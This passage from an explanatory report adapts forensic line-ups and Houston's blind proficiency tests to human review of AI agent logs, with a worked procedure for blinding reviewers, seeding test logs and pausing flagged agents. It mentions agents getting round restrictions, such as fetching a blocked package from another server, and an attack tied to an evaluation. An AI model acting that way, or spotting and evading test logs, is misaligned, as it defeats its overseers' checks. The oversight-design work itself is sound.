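The line-up prevented many false matches but also more than two fifths of the correct ones. Students often chose a filler print even when the suspect's print was the correct match. A match to the suspect became stronger evidence of guilt, but "no match" became weaker evidence of innocence.

Advocates of line-ups had expected examiners to become less overconfident when they learned they had chosen a filler. Rath and colleagues found the opposite, both with these undergraduates and in a second experiment with forensic science students. Neither group had professional experience. The first experiment also included no biasing story about the suspect, so it measured how much harder a line-up makes the task, but not how well a line-up protects against bias.

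A line-up for AI logs might place a flagged log among three harmless ones from similar tasks. If the reviewer could pick only one, the method would be a poor choice where a miss could do serious harm, because it would lose so many correct detections. Asking for a separate verdict on each log would avoid forcing a choice, and the harmless logs would test whether the reviewer raises false alarms.

### Blind proficiency tests

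Most laboratories test their examiners openly, so the examiners know to take extra care. In a blind proficiency test, the laboratory slips a case with a known answer into ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 US study that used open and blind tests and found more errors of both kinds on the blind samples.

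Hundl and colleagues describe the blind tests that the Houston Forensic Science Center began in 2015. A quality team separate from the examiners invents a suspect, prepares the evidence and submits it through the police property room under the name of a real officer who has agreed. By 2018 the target was to add test cases equal to 5% of each section's monthly work.

The laboratory completed 901 of these cases by the end of that year and judged every result satisfactory. Analysts recognized 51 as tests, some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, and one because a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and fines them $1 for a wrong guess, and it learns from the tests they spot how to make later ones more convincing.

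Reviewers can avoid wrong verdicts and still leave many cases undecided. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners declared no false matches or false exclusions, but they answered "inconclusive" for 31% of the pairs that came from the same gun and 74% of the pairs that didn't. Some of the evidence was deliberately poor, and "inconclusive" was often a reasonable answer. A log-review team that counted only wrong verdicts could record no errors even if its reviewers called most harmless logs "unclear".

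Houston also ran 40 blind verifications, in which a second firearms examiner could not see the first one's notes. In eight of them, the examiners disagreed at first but resolved it by discussion. Hundl and colleagues give no figure for ordinary verifications, so it isn't clear how many of these disagreements would have surfaced without blinding.

Hundl and colleagues estimate that the program needs about two full-time staff. Supplies cost little except in toxicology, which spent almost $29,000 on them in 2018. A developer would save on supplies but would still need people to make convincing logs. An automated reviewer might also recognize artificial logs as readily as analysts noticed neat handwriting.

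Two of Houston's precautions would carry over well. The laboratory kept its invented suspects out of state and national databases, and a developer should likewise keep test logs out of a system's incident record, where they could create a false conduct label. Houston also rechecked surprising results. When one analyst reported an unexpected drug, the quality team turned out to have contaminated the sample.

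These line-up and blind-test results all come from fingerprints, firearms and other physical evidence. They show that a laboratory can run the procedures, but not how much the procedures would improve verdicts on AI logs.

### A worked procedure for a labelled model

A developer can combine several of these methods. Suppose it has several models with no risk label and one labelled Critical that produces 100,000 logs a month.

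1. The developer uses the label to decide how much to read and where to set the monitor's flagging threshold. It might read every log from the labelled model and a random tenth of the others. It writes down both choices and doesn't alter them for individual cases. If the monitor performs like the one in the first invented example, it flags 1,089 of the labelled model's logs, 90 of them dangerous.
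2. Software strips the names, labels and scores from the flagged logs. It mixes them with flagged logs from the other models and with test logs, so that reviewers can't assume that everything in the queue comes from the dangerous system.
3. A first reviewer reads each log and answers a specific question, such as "Did the agent get round a restriction?" The reviewer then sees the agent's permissions and the state of the network, and records any change. The software locks both answers.
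4. The software reveals the earlier score, the model's name and its label. The reviewer can revise the verdict but must give a reason, and the locked answers stay on file.
5. Whoever decides what to do combines the locked finding with the label's base rate, once. Only the locked finding goes into the model's incident record.

In step 3, the reviewer could also state how strongly the log supports the answer. Thompson points out that forensic examiners can do this in words instead of numbers. The person in step 5 would then have more information than just "dangerous" or "harmless".

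For example, a reviewer might first answer "unclear" for the log in which an agent's download was blocked and it fetched the package from another server. The reviewer then sees from the permissions that the agent was allowed to use the second server and changes the answer to "no". If the reviewer changes it again to "yes" after seeing "Critical", the file will show that only the label and the earlier score prompted the change, and a manager can ask why.

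To measure both error rates, the developer follows Houston's 5% and adds 54 test logs a month to the reviewers' queue. Half are harmless logs that investigators have already cleared after a false alarm, and half are real logs with a harmful action inserted. If reviewers catch 24 of the 27 dangerous logs, their estimated recall is 89%, with a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 96%. After a year at the same rate, the interval would narrow to 85% to 92%. The developer should report "unclear" verdicts separately and run another batch of dangerous logs through the automated monitor to measure what it misses.

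The same test logs can be used to measure the label's effect. In step 4, the software could attribute a random half of them to the labelled model and the rest to an unlabelled one. Over a year, reviewers would see the label on about 162 harmless test logs. If they wrongly called 16 of these dangerous before the reveal and 29 after it, while their verdicts on the other half stayed the same, the label would have raised their false positive rate by 8 percentage points. Comparing their verdicts on the dangerous test logs before and after the reveal would show whether the label also helped them catch dangerous logs they had missed.

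Reviewers would handle 1,143 logs a month from the labelled model and the test set. If each log takes 15 minutes and the later stages add five minutes per log, the monthly work rises from about 286 hours to 381. The developer must also pay the people who prepare the test logs.

### Urgent cases

An intrusion may spread while somebody carefully reviews a log without knowing which system wrote it. A developer can address this risk by containing the problem before the blind review begins. Under this procedure, when the monitor raises a serious flag, it pauses the agent, suspends its credentials and saves the log. OpenAI's misalignment monitor can already pause a task without waiting for a person.

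A developer needs less certainty to pause a task than to reach a verdict on it, because a pause can usually be undone. In the worked procedure, the monitor pauses 90 dangerous tasks and 999 harmless ones a month. These pauses are worthwhile if each correct one prevents, during the review, more than about 11 times the harm that an unnecessary one causes. They probably are worthwhile for an agent exploring an outside network. But stopping an agent that runs a hospital's appointment system might itself do serious harm, so the developer would need a milder measure, such as blocking new connections.

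The person who contains the problem should know the system's record. Knowing it might have made OpenAI's June alert look more serious. If the rule had been to contain first, the on-call staff would have paused the evaluation while someone examined the logs. Nobody can say whether that would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

The later reviewer should not be able to tell how alarmed the responders were. If staff pause only the tasks that worry them, the pause becomes another risk label. The developer can avoid this by pausing every task above the same threshold, or by hiding both the pause and the model's name from the reviewer.

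Some emergencies leave no time for a blind review of the log before a larger decision, such as withdrawing a model from all its users. The people responsible should use everything they know, including the label, and write down what they relied on. A second reviewer can still read the log blind the next day, before the incident is added to the system's record and influences how people read its other logs.
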